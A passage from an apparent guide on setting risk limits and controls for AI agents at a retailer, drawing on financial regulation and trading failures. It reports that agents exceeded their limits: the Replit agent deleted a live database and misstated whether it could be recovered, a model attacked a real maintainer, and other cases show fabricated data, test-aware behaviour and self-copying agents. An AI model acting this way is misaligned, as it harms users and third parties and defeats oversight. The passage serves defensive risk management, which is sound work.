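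Multiplying these figures gives the most the agent could pay out before anyone checked. If 20 copies can each handle up to 15 claims an hour, make payments of up to $50 without approval, and run unattended for 72 hours, the maximum is 20 × 15 × $50 × 72, or $1.08 million. An engineer who doubled the number of copies to clear a backlog would double that maximum without changing the agent's grade on any of the three scales.

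### How much autonomy UK financial firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's fourth joint survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80 per cent had deployed agents and another 14 per cent planned to within a year.

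Most of this use involved limited autonomy. Agents supported human decisions at 80 per cent of the firms and carried out actions within predefined rules at 46 per cent. At 22 per cent, agents had what the survey called conditional autonomy, meaning that certain actions needed a person's approval. Only 2 per cent, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9 per cent used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive activities such as trading, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. The retailer's refund agent would be unusual by this standard.

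These are percentages of firms, so a bank with one agent has the same weight as a bank with a thousand. Firms also described their own agents, and "within predefined rules" could apply to an agent that renames files or to one that makes payments worth millions. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a full picture of the sector.

The survey's findings on measurement are more worrying. While 94 per cent of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. If 80 per cent have agents, then at least roughly 30 per cent have agents without reporting any ongoing monitoring. Those firms would find it hard to show what their agents had done, even if they could state what the agents were allowed to do.

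### What a clean test can show

The manager can test the refund agent on claims that experienced clerks have already decided and count its harmful errors, which here means payments that the firm should have refused. If the agent makes none in 3,000 claims, the test suggests that such errors are rare, but it doesn't show that the agent never makes them.

Let *p* be the true chance of a harmful error on any one claim, and assume that the claims are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of handling one claim without a harmful error is 1 − p, and the chance of handling *n* claims without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

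(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

For 3,000 clean claims the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the agent's true error rate were 0.1 per cent or higher, no more than about one such test in twenty would come out clean. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. At 876,000 claims a year, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 876 wrong payments, or about $26,000 at $30 each. The retailer can easily tolerate that loss but not 876 leaks of customer data, so a test result that is good enough for one kind of harm might be useless for another.

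A run of 300 claims without a harmful error supports only a bound of 1 per cent, and a bound of 0.01 per cent takes 30,000. A single harmful error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the agent made 30 wrong payments in 3,000, the observed rate would match the manager's estimate of 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound would be about 1.36 per cent. The expected yearly loss under the $50 cap could then be as much as $356,000, up from the earlier estimate of $263,000.

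### When the bound fails

The calculation treats each test claim as an independent trial, but test claims are often not independent. If an engineer wrote 30 basic stories about missing parcels and generated 100 versions of each by changing names and prices, the agent might handle all the versions of a story in the same way. The test would then provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the bound would be close to 10 per cent.

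It also assumes that the people checking the results notice every harmful error. If they miss half, they detect errors at half the true rate, so the bound doubles to 6/n. This matters for refunds, because a false claim with a convincing photograph may deceive the clerk as well as the agent.

A larger difficulty is that live claims may differ from test claims. Suppose that 5 per cent of live claims come from fraudsters using a trick that the test didn't include, and that the agent pays half of them. Its live error rate would be at least 2.5 per cent, 25 times the 0.1 per cent bound from a test of 3,000 claims with no errors. Fraudsters look for whatever works, so their share of claims would probably grow. The Financial Stability Board recommends testing an agent by having people try to push it outside its defined limits. That can uncover tricks before criminals do, but the testers' success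 rate doesn't measure the agent's error rate in ordinary work, because they deliberately choose hard cases.

The evidence is also specific to the version of the agent that was tested. After the supplier changes the model, the 3,000 clean claims are evidence about a system that the retailer no longer runs. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend that software check regularly with the supplier for a new version and change the agent's status in the inventory when it finds one. Retesting on 3,000 claims takes 100 hours if a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, so a firm whose supplier releases a new model every month may settle for a smaller test and a weaker bound. New instructions or tools can also change an agent's behaviour, and are easier to overlook because the firm's own staff make the change.

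A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, such as an invented customer name or an order number in the wrong format. A longer test doesn't solve this, because even a million test claims completed without an error would only show how the agent handles claims that look like tests. Copies of real claims, with their original spelling mistakes and attachments, make the test harder for the model to recognise.

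Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, as another way to notice when live behaviour departs from tested behaviour. Software converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the average for recent live work with the average for approved tests. A moderate difference leads to a human review, and a large or lasting one takes the agent out of service. In their simulation, the method caught every agent whose reasoning they had artificially shifted and left the unchanged ones running.

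The result depended heavily on the method used to set the threshold. A common method, which compares two halves of the test data, wrongly flagged about 90 per cent of the unchanged Tier 1 agents. It didn't account for the greater variation in an average over 100 live cases than in one over several hundred tests. The simulation used artificial data and no working agents. The paper also acknowledges that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its output. A model that wrote the usual reasoning and then did something else would still pass the check.

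Checking a random sample of real payments after the agent has made them avoids several of these problems, because the claims are real and the agent cannot tell which ones a clerk will examine later. A clerk who checked 100 refunds a week would cover 5,200 in a year. If none were wrong and the model had not changed, that would put an upper bound of about 0.06 per cent on the error rate. The customers would already have the money, though, so this method suits errors that the retailer can tolerate while it learns about them.

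The rate of rare, severe errors still cannot be measured in practice. If each year counts as one trial, the board would need 300 years without a $5 million loss to support its 1 per cent ceiling. The retailer therefore has to control the risk of leaks and deletions mainly by restricting what the agent can access.

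## Dividing the tolerance into limits for each agent

The board's $600,000 ceiling on expected losses covers every agent the retailer runs, so the refund manager can't choose a cap until someone decides how much of that sum the refund agent may use. Banks find this step hard. *Risk Appetite Frameworks* (2014), by IACPM, a trade association of credit portfolio managers, and the accounting firm PwC, reports a survey of 78 financial institutions. Of these, 68 per cent named allocating risk appetite as a challenge, more than named anything else. Nearly all had divided their appetite at least one level below the whole firm, but only 42 per cent went three levels down and 10 per cent four. One respondent was still waiting to see whether front-line officers needed a share.

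A bank can leave front-line officers without personal limits and rely on their judgement and their managers, but the refund agent needs a numerical limit because the payment system has to accept or reject each payment.

### What the 2013 Principles ask of a limit

The Financial Stability Board wants limits to be specific, measurable and regularly monitored, and not overly complicated, ambiguous or subjective. "Keep refund errors reasonable" is too vague and subjective to meet this standard. A better limit is "Pay no more than $40,000 in refunds a day", because the payment records show the running total at any moment. For risks with no natural measure in numbers, APRA, Australia's supervisor of banks and insurers, accepts a tolerance in words if people can tell when the firm has exceeded it, as they can with the retailer's ban on irrecoverably deleting customer data.

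A limit should also fit the business as it is and be based on assumptions about the future. A daily limit that suits July will block legitimate refunds after Christmas, and one the manager calculates from last year's claims will be wrong if the retailer opens in a new country.

The Principles let firms look at their competitors' limits but warn against relying strictly on the comparison or simply adopting the regulator's maximum. A rival that lets its agent refund $500 without approval may have tested the agent on ten times as many claims, may be able to absorb larger losses, or may have set the limit too high.

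### From $100,000 to a cap on each refund

Suppose the finance chief gives the refund agent $100,000 of the $600,000. The manager starts cautiously, sending the agent a random 200,000 of the year's 876,000 claims and leaving the rest to clerks. The agent has made no harmful errors in a test of 3,000 claims, so by the 3/n rule the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1 per cent. The cap follows in two steps:

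200,000 claims × 0.1% = 200 wrong payments

$100,000 ÷ 200 = $500 for each wrong payment

This assumes that every wrong payment costs the full $500, although the average claim is $45. That overstates the likely loss from honest mistakes, but it is sensible for fraud, since anyone who works out the cap will claim just below it.

The cap depends as much on the number of claims as on the error rate. If the agent handled all 876,000 claims at the same error rate, the cap would have to fall to $114. A manager who gives the agent more claims without lowering the cap uses more of the board's tolerance, even if the error rate stays the same.

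A cap of $5,000 would allow only 20 wrong payments a year, an error rate of 0.01 per cent. Evidence that the rate is that low would require about 30,000 test claims without a harmful error, which would take 1,000 hours of a clerk's time. The average claim is $45 and few customers ask for more than $500, so it would probably be cheaper to leave the large claims to clerks.

### Hard limits, early warnings and a reserve

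A cap on each refund does not limit the number of refunds. At the post-Christmas peak of about 1,640 claims a day, an agent that paid $500 on every claim would lose nearly $2.5 million over a three-day weekend. That is about twice the loss that would make the retailer miss a payment to its suppliers.

The retailer therefore also needs a *hard limit* on the daily total, at which the agent must stop paying. On an ordinary day the agent pays about 548 claims at an average of $45, or roughly $25,000. A hard limit of $40,000 leaves room for busy days and holds the loss from a three-day failure to $120,000. In the weeks after Christmas, valid claims would total about $75,000 a day, so the retailer would need a separate limit for that season, perhaps $100,000.

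An *early-warning level* sits below the limit, and someone must be told or must act when the agent reaches it. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that only a few of them had early-warning levels for everything they reported to the board. The ECB's *SSM supervisory statement on governance and risk appetite* (2016) describes this as sound practice, along with deciding in advance how to respond to a warning.

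The refund manager might set the early-warning level at $32,000 a day. But an agent paying $500 on each of its 23 claims an hour would go from $32,000 to $40,000 in about 40 minutes. At three in the morning nobody would respond in time, so the hard limit has to work without staff.

Early warnings are more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a rising error rate. If 0.1 per cent of refunds were wrong, about one in ten of the clerk's weekly samples of 100 would contain at least one wrong refund, but only about one in 200 would contain two or more. The manager could decide beforehand to look more closely after one wrong refund and, after two in the same week, to reduce the cap to $50 until the agent has passed a new test. APRA similarly suggests that firms choose key indicators and set thresholds for them around the tolerance.

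The finance chief shouldn't give out the whole $600,000. The retailer also has an agent that maintains customer records and twenty software agents that update different parts of the website. One possible division is:

| Recipient | Expected loss a year | How the retailer arrives at it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | $100,000 | Up to 200 wrong payments of $500 |
| Twenty software agents | $400,000 | 20 agents × 2% chance × $1 million |
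| Customer-records agent | $20,000 | 400 corrections at $50 |
| Unallocated reserve | $80,000 | Kept for new agents and wrong estimates |
| Total | $600,000 | |

The ECB similarly expects banks to set annual limits that leave room within their overall appetite even after a breach. The retailer is likely to need its reserve when an agent's model changes. If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model and the manager has time to retest only 2,000 claims, a clean result supports a bound of 0.15 per cent, and the expected loss could be as high as $150,000. The finance chief can add $50,000 from the reserve to the agent's limit while testing continues. Without a reserve, the manager would have to reduce the cap to about $333 immediately.

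### One fault in twenty agents

The retailer's engineers judge that each software agent has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a $1 million incident, such as a checkout page that rejects every order. The expected loss is therefore $20,000 a year per agent, or $400,000 for all twenty.

The board's other ceiling, a chance of at most 1 per cent a year of losing $5 million or more, is harder to divide. On these assumptions, no single agent can lose $5 million, so reviewers who assessed the twenty agents separately would put the chance of such a loss at zero each time and approve every agent. The chance that the agents' combined losses reach $5 million depends on whether they tend to fail at the same time.

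Suppose first that the failures are independent. Losing $5 million then takes at least five incidents in one year. The chance of exactly *k* incidents is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of twenty, multiplied by the chance that those agents fail and the others don't:

C(20, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁻ᵏ

The results for every *k* from 5 to 20 add up to about 0.004 per cent, or one year in 26,000, so the retailer would be far below the ceiling.

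Now suppose the whole 2 per cent comes from one fault that all twenty agents share, such as an error in their model. In 98 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other two every agent fails and the retailer loses $20 million. The expected loss is still $400,000, so the table above would look the same. But the chance of losing $5 million or more is now 2 per cent, twice what the board allows, and a $20 million loss would use up the retailer's entire risk capacity.

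Most real sets of agents probably lie between these extremes. The retailer can move towards the safer one by dividing its agents into isolated groups, so that a fault in one group can't reach the others. The next table assumes that agents within a group always fail together and that groups fail independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Loss from one fault | Chance of losing $5m or more in a year | Expected loss |
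|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent agents | $1m | 0.004% | $400,000 |
| Ten groups of two | $2m | 0.09% | $400,000 |
| Five groups of four | $4m | 0.4% | $400,000 |
| Four groups of five | $5m | 7.8% | $400,000 |
| One group of twenty | $20m | 2% | $400,000 |

With five groups of four agents, a single fault costs $4 million, so two groups would have to fail in the same year for losses to reach $5 million. The chance of that is about 0.4 per cent, which satisfies the board. Four groups of five would not satisfy it, because a single fault in any group would cost $5 million.

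The finance chief should report the largest loss from one fault as well as the chance of passing $5 million, because four groups of five are worse than no isolation by the board's measure. Few directors would agree with that ranking if they saw the $5 million and $20 million losses side by side.

The groups also have to be isolated in practice. If all five run the same version of a model, an error in that version reaches every agent. The retailer can install each new version in one group at a time, give the groups separate login credentials and confine each to its own part of the website. Some shared weaknesses will remain. If a quarter of each agent's 2 per cent came from faults that affect all the groups, the chance of losing $5 million or more would rise from 0.4 to about 0.7 per cent. That is still under the ceiling but leaves little room for the other agents, one of which could leak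 customer records.

Nobody can measure that quarter in advance, but engineers can list what the agents have in common. Each shared item they remove makes the calculation for independent groups more believable.

### How far a second supplier helps

Banks have long faced a version of this problem, because a hundred loans to builders in one city can default together. The ECB's supervisors found that banks' limits didn't cover enough of these concentrations, and recommended limits on lending to single borrowers, groups of large borrowers, sectors and countries. The closest equivalent for a firm that runs agents is a limit on how many may depend on one model supplier.

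Using a second supplier helps if the first has an outage, withdraws a model or releases a faulty version. It helps less with mistakes of judgement, because models from different companies tend to make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

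Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points once the researchers allowed for other factors. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their suppliers and designs differed. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A retailer that buys models from two companies may therefore find that they make many of the same mistakes.

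Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three developers' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

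*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) disputes what such figures mean. The excess agreement researchers find depends on how often they assume independent models would agree, and on which models and questions they compare. For instance, two models may both miss a question because it is hard, and a baseline that ignores difficulty would count this as evidence that the models are similar. This objection matters less to the retailer than to someone studying the models. If two agents accept a forged receipt, the retailer loses the same money whether the cause is similar training or a good forgery, and a second supplier would not have prevented the loss in either case.

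These results come from exam questions and forecasts, and from models older than those on sale in late 2026, so the retailer can't use them to calculate the chance that twenty website agents fail together. They are still a good reason not to assume that agents from two suppliers fail independently.

The same caution applies when one agent checks another. Suppose the refund agent pays 1 per cent of claims wrongly and a second agent reviews every payment. If the reviewer misses one wrong payment in ten, 0.1 per cent of claims are still paid wrongly, but this rises to 0.6 per cent if it misses six in ten because it accepts the same false claims as the refund agent. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. They advise calibrating each pair of models against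 known correct answers, which for the retailer means claims that people have decided.

### Failures that arise between agents

The calculations above allow for agents failing at the same time, but not for agents passing work to one another. When they do, they can also fail in ways that testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six failure modes that can occur even when one organisation controls every agent. The retail examples here are invented.

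| Failure mode | How it might appear at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent misreads a delivery date, and three others act on it |
| Communication failure | "Refunded" means approved to one agent and paid to another |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models all accept the same forged receipt |
| Conformity bias | Agents discussing a claim settle on an early wrong answer and reinforce it |
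| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders stock for a sale without allowing for another's plan to raise the price |
| Mixed motives | An agent with a target for fast refunds works against one with a target for low fraud |

A hypothetical example in the 2025 report shows why these failures make a tolerance harder to divide. A manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. The company commits millions before its managers notice. The forecasting agent can't spend anything, so a finance chief who looked only at its own actions would give it almost none of the tolerance and test it lightly. Its share should account for what other agents do with its forecasts.

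Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Mixing models from different companies did not stop the error from spreading. The error only wasted time, but agents with a budget could also have spent money.

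An agent can also get around its limits through another agent, even if the limits themselves are sound. In what security engineers call a *confused deputy* failure, an agent that lacks permission for an action asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. The retailer might forbid its software agents to make payments, but one of them could still ask the refund agent to compensate a customer. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive step, instead of trusting a request because it came from inside the firm.

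Some agents can start other agents and give them work. If the retailer's limit were $40,000 a day per agent, an agent that started a copy of itself would double the amount at risk. The copy might also keep running after staff had shut down the original. The daily limit should therefore apply to the whole refund system, however many copies it runs, and the retailer should limit the number of copies separately.

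Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose recording in the inventory which agents rely on which, so that an organisation can see which agents another's failure could affect. In their simulation of 17 agents, when one agent failed validation, the software blocked the six that depended on it, directly or through others, and left the remaining ten running. This result was inevitable because the software follows the recorded links. It would miss any link that nobody had recorded, which could include a shared folder like the one that helped spread the false belief in the AI Village.

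A firm can look for unrecorded links by testing the agents together. Reid and colleagues advise running them in a controlled copy of their working environment and introducing faults, such as a corrupted message or an unavailable agent, to see whether the system contains or amplifies them. If a tenfold error in one forecast leads to $300,000 of orders in such a test, the finance chief can use that figure for the whole chain.

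### Too many limits, and limits too loose to matter

Setting five limits on each of its 22 agents to guard against all these dangers would give the retailer 110 limits. If each gave a false alarm one day in a hundred, staff would receive about one a day and would probably learn to dismiss them. The Financial Stability Board tells firms to weigh wider coverage against the cost and effectiveness of monitoring. Some of the institutions that IACPM and PwC surveyed thought a very detailed allocation could cost more than it was worth.

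Directors need far fewer measures than the people who run the agents. In 2016, the ECB's supervisors found that 20 to 30 measures covering all of a bank's risks could be appropriate for its board. The ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) gives a range of 20 to 40 or more, depending on the bank, and warns that a very high or very low number may prevent meaningful discussion. A retailer's directors might need only four for agents: total expected loss, the largest loss from one fault, the share of agents that depend on the largest supplier, and any breach of the ban on deleting data. The refund manager would watch the daily payments.

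A limit can also be too high to stop anything. Merrill Lynch, a US broker, automatically limited the size of the orders it sent to stock exchanges. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the limit was 5 million shares per order, or roughly 63 days' trading. The SEC (2016), the US markets regulator, found that such high limits made the controls ineffective and that Merrill had caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. The firm agreed to pay a $12.5 million penalty.

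In one of these cases, Fortune (2016) reported, a trader worried that an order to sell 400,000 shares in the oil company Anadarko might not go through, and entered a new order for 150,000 without cancelling the first. Anadarko's share price fell from more than $90 to 1 cent in less than a second, then recovered much of the loss. Merrill's control would have allowed an order for 10 million shares. It was specific, measurable and automatic, so it met several of the criteria in the 2013 Principles, but nobody had based it on the orders traders actually placed.

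Under the ECB's draft guide, banks should not set limits so high that they have no real possibility of breaching them, or avoid breaches by adjusting limits too often. After receiving more than 1,000 comments, the ECB decided to replace the draft with a report on good practices, which it plans to publish in early 2027.

The retailer can check whether a proposed limit is too tight or too loose by applying it to last year's records. If a daily limit of $40,000 would have stopped the agent on 60 ordinary days, it is too tight, and the manager will soon ask for a higher one. If no day came near the limit, the manager should add an invented fault to the records, such as an agent that pays every claim twice, and see whether the limit would stop the agent. On an ordinary day, that fault would raise payments from $25,000 to $50,000. A limit of $40,000 would stop the agent before the end of the day,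 but a limit of $100,000, left in place after the Christmas season, would let the fault continue until somebody noticed.

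## Building limits into software and human approval

The refund agent's $40,000 daily limit protects the retailer only if something blocks payments beyond it. Stockbrokers faced this problem early because they let software spend large sums faster than staff could follow. Merrill Lynch's order limits worked automatically but were too high to be effective. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had set a low limit on one of its accounts, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.

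### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight made unintended trades that cost it more than $460 million, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that stopped this code once an order was complete, and didn't retest the code afterwards.

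In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning Power Peg on. A technician didn't copy the code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, while the eighth ran the old code and kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. It made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

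Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If Knight's unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second. The limit didn't stop the orders because Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent them. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It didn't display the limits either, so whoever was watching had to know them already.

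Staff then tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before and decided that they met the regulator's requirements. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS went wrong. A retailer could make the same mistake by confirming that its payment system rejects a refund of $501 without checking what would stop 10,000 refunds of $499.

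In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask, as it should have, whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first in which the SEC enforced its Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

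### What the trading rules require

The Market Access Rule dates from 2010 and applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. A broker's controls must block certain orders before they reach the exchange. These include any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold, and any order that looks like a mistake because of its price or size or because it duplicates another order.

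The rule also requires the broker to keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC counted as a violation even though the wording was an accident.

The European Union's standards for algorithmic trading, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, are more detailed. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of each order, and the number of messages they send to an exchange. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use.

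The limit on repetition most closely matches Knight's fault, since the old code made nearly 19,000 trades for the average customer order. Cancelling unexecuted orders would have helped less, because it can't reverse a completed trade.

### The same controls for a refund agent

Most of these requirements have a fairly direct equivalent for the retailer.

| Trading control | Equivalent for the refund agent |
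|---|---|
| Check the price and size of each order | Reject any refund above $500, or above what the customer paid |
| Block orders past a firm-wide threshold | Stop all refunds by the agent at $40,000 a day |
| Block duplicate orders | Allow one refund for each item sold |
| Switch off after repeated executions | Stop after 50 refunds in an hour, in ordinary weeks, until the manager restarts the agent |
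| Have a second technician check new code | Require two people to approve any change to the agent's limits or permissions |
| Cancel all unexecuted orders | Withdraw the agent's access and cancel every refund still waiting to go out |

The payment system, not the agent's instructions, has to enforce the caps, and it has to count refunds it has accepted but not yet paid. Knight's position limits for its trading groups left out outstanding orders, and the retailer could make the same error if it ran many copies of the agent. Suppose the day's total is $39,500 and 20 copies check it at the same moment. Each finds room for one more $500 refund, all 20 pay, and the total reaches $49,500. To prevent this, the payment system can set the money aside as it accepts each request, so the second copy finds no room left.

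An *allow-list* names the tools an agent may use, and software blocks all others. It is safer than a list of forbidden tools because a new tool stays blocked until someone adds it to the list. The list can also restrict how the agent uses each tool. For example, if the payment tool can send money only to the card used for the order, the agent can't pay a stranger, whatever it reads in a claim.

*Expiring credentials* remove access that people forget about. A credential is the digital key that lets an agent into a system. If the refund agent's key expires every hour and only the refund system can renew it, a copy that somebody left running loses access even if nobody remembers it. Power Peg stayed usable for nine years after Knight stopped needing it, and an unused permission can remain in a system for just as long. The Financial Stability Board goes further in its consultation text and suggests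 software that grants, changes or withdraws an agent's permissions in real time, depending on its behaviour and circumstances.

Staff should be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. A stop message works only if the agent reads it and complies, but withdrawing the agent's key to the payment system blocks its payments even if it ignores the message. Staff should practise this before they need it, since Knight Capital's technicians made the firm's 2012 trading failure worse by improvising.

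Stopping the agent doesn't recover money already paid. If the retailer holds each refund for a day, about $25,000 of payments will normally be waiting when someone stops the agent, and staff can cancel the bad ones. Stopping a software agent is harder, because it may be halfway through changing the checkout page. The Financial Stability Board therefore includes gradual forms of the "kill switch", in which a system hands its work back to people in stages.

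### What supervisors suggest and what developers do

The FSB's consultation text lists more controls for agents. Under these controls, firms define which actions are prohibited and which need a person's approval, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the task a person originally set. They give each agent its own identifier so staff can tell which agent did what. They limit each agent's contact with outside systems and other agents until they are confident it can interact with them safely. An agent, and any agent it starts, gets only the permissions its task requires, which security engineers call *least privilege*.

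The Financial Stability Board is stricter about agents that handle money. It suggests approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, a record of every transaction, and restrictions on direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. In one of its examples, a financial institution barred its agent from all financial transactions until the institution had done more testing.

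The consultation text doesn't suggest a value above which people should approve transactions. In the final version, the FSB called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune. A firm still has to use its own risk tolerance to decide which uses are higher-risk and where to set the approval threshold.

Some evidence suggests that developers have been slow to restrict agents' access. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had built agents for users and worked on the agents' risks. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and described the controls they used. Nine described controls on the data or tools an agent could access, and eight had limited its tools or simplified its surroundings. Seven had people confirm or revise the agent's actions, and three stopped it when it ran for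 too long.

These numbers probably understate how common the controls are, because a developer who didn't mention access control for one risk may have used it for another. But the researchers recruited people who had dealt with such risks, at a company with an AI ethics board, so other developers may do less. The study covers only one company and relies on the developers' own accounts.

The interviews also help explain why developers hold back on controls. Twenty-two of the 35 said that controls added engineering work, and twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance. One told Lee and colleagues that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they relied on another language model. Several developers had put their rules in the agent's instructions, and one of them observed that these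 weren't really constraints, because an agent could break them. A cap in the payment system doesn't have this weakness, because it is ordinary software that compares two numbers.

### Three agents with too much access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. Although he had told it to make no further changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

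Lemkin's instruction was unambiguous, but the agent still had permission to delete data. Masad's remedy changed what the agent could reach, so it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets a request. The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered, which is a reason for the retailer to test its backups itself.

The second case was at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025, and that the agent had chosen to delete part of the system and rebuild it. A service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. It then required a colleague's review for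 access to live systems.

Amazon may be right about the cause, but it would need the same safeguards either way. An agent that works under an employee's account can do everything the employee can. Some of the IBM developers deliberately gave their agents the same permissions as the user. This stops an agent from showing people data they aren't entitled to see, but it doesn't limit the agent to the access its task needs. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations can give staff broad permissions because most people act in good faith, fear the consequences of misconduct and work fairly slowly, but these assumptions don't hold for agents.

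In the third case, the agent had access to systems outside the organisation running it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted.

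The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A firm therefore can't rely on an agent's correct answers about right and wrong to control its actions. The model couldn't have reached the project if the test system had been disconnected from the internet.

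These cases show that broad permissions can go unnoticed until an agent uses them, even at organisations with a great deal of technical expertise. The cases became public because something went wrong, so they don't indicate how often agents with broad access cause harm.

### Thresholds learned from past work

Fixed caps cover only the quantities someone thought to limit. Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, tested RATION, a system that adds limits based on an agent's own history. It is a defence against instructions hidden in the web pages, files and messages an agent reads.

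RATION first takes limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment. It then allows only the tools used in past runs of similar tasks. It also uses those runs to set thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is the level that 95 per cent of those runs stayed within.

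The system blocks any action that breaks a limit drawn from the user's request or uses a tool outside the allow-list. When an action would exceed a learned threshold, the system instead pauses the agent, prompts it to reconsider, and raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. If 95 per cent of refund claims took nine tool calls or fewer, the agent would pause before the tenth call and then again after about 13, 20 and 30. After five pauses, the threshold would be more than seven times its original level. The threshold therefore serves as an early warning, and the retailer would still need a hard limit above it.

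Du and colleagues tested the system on four sets of simulated tasks in which attackers tried to redirect the agent.

| Test set | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
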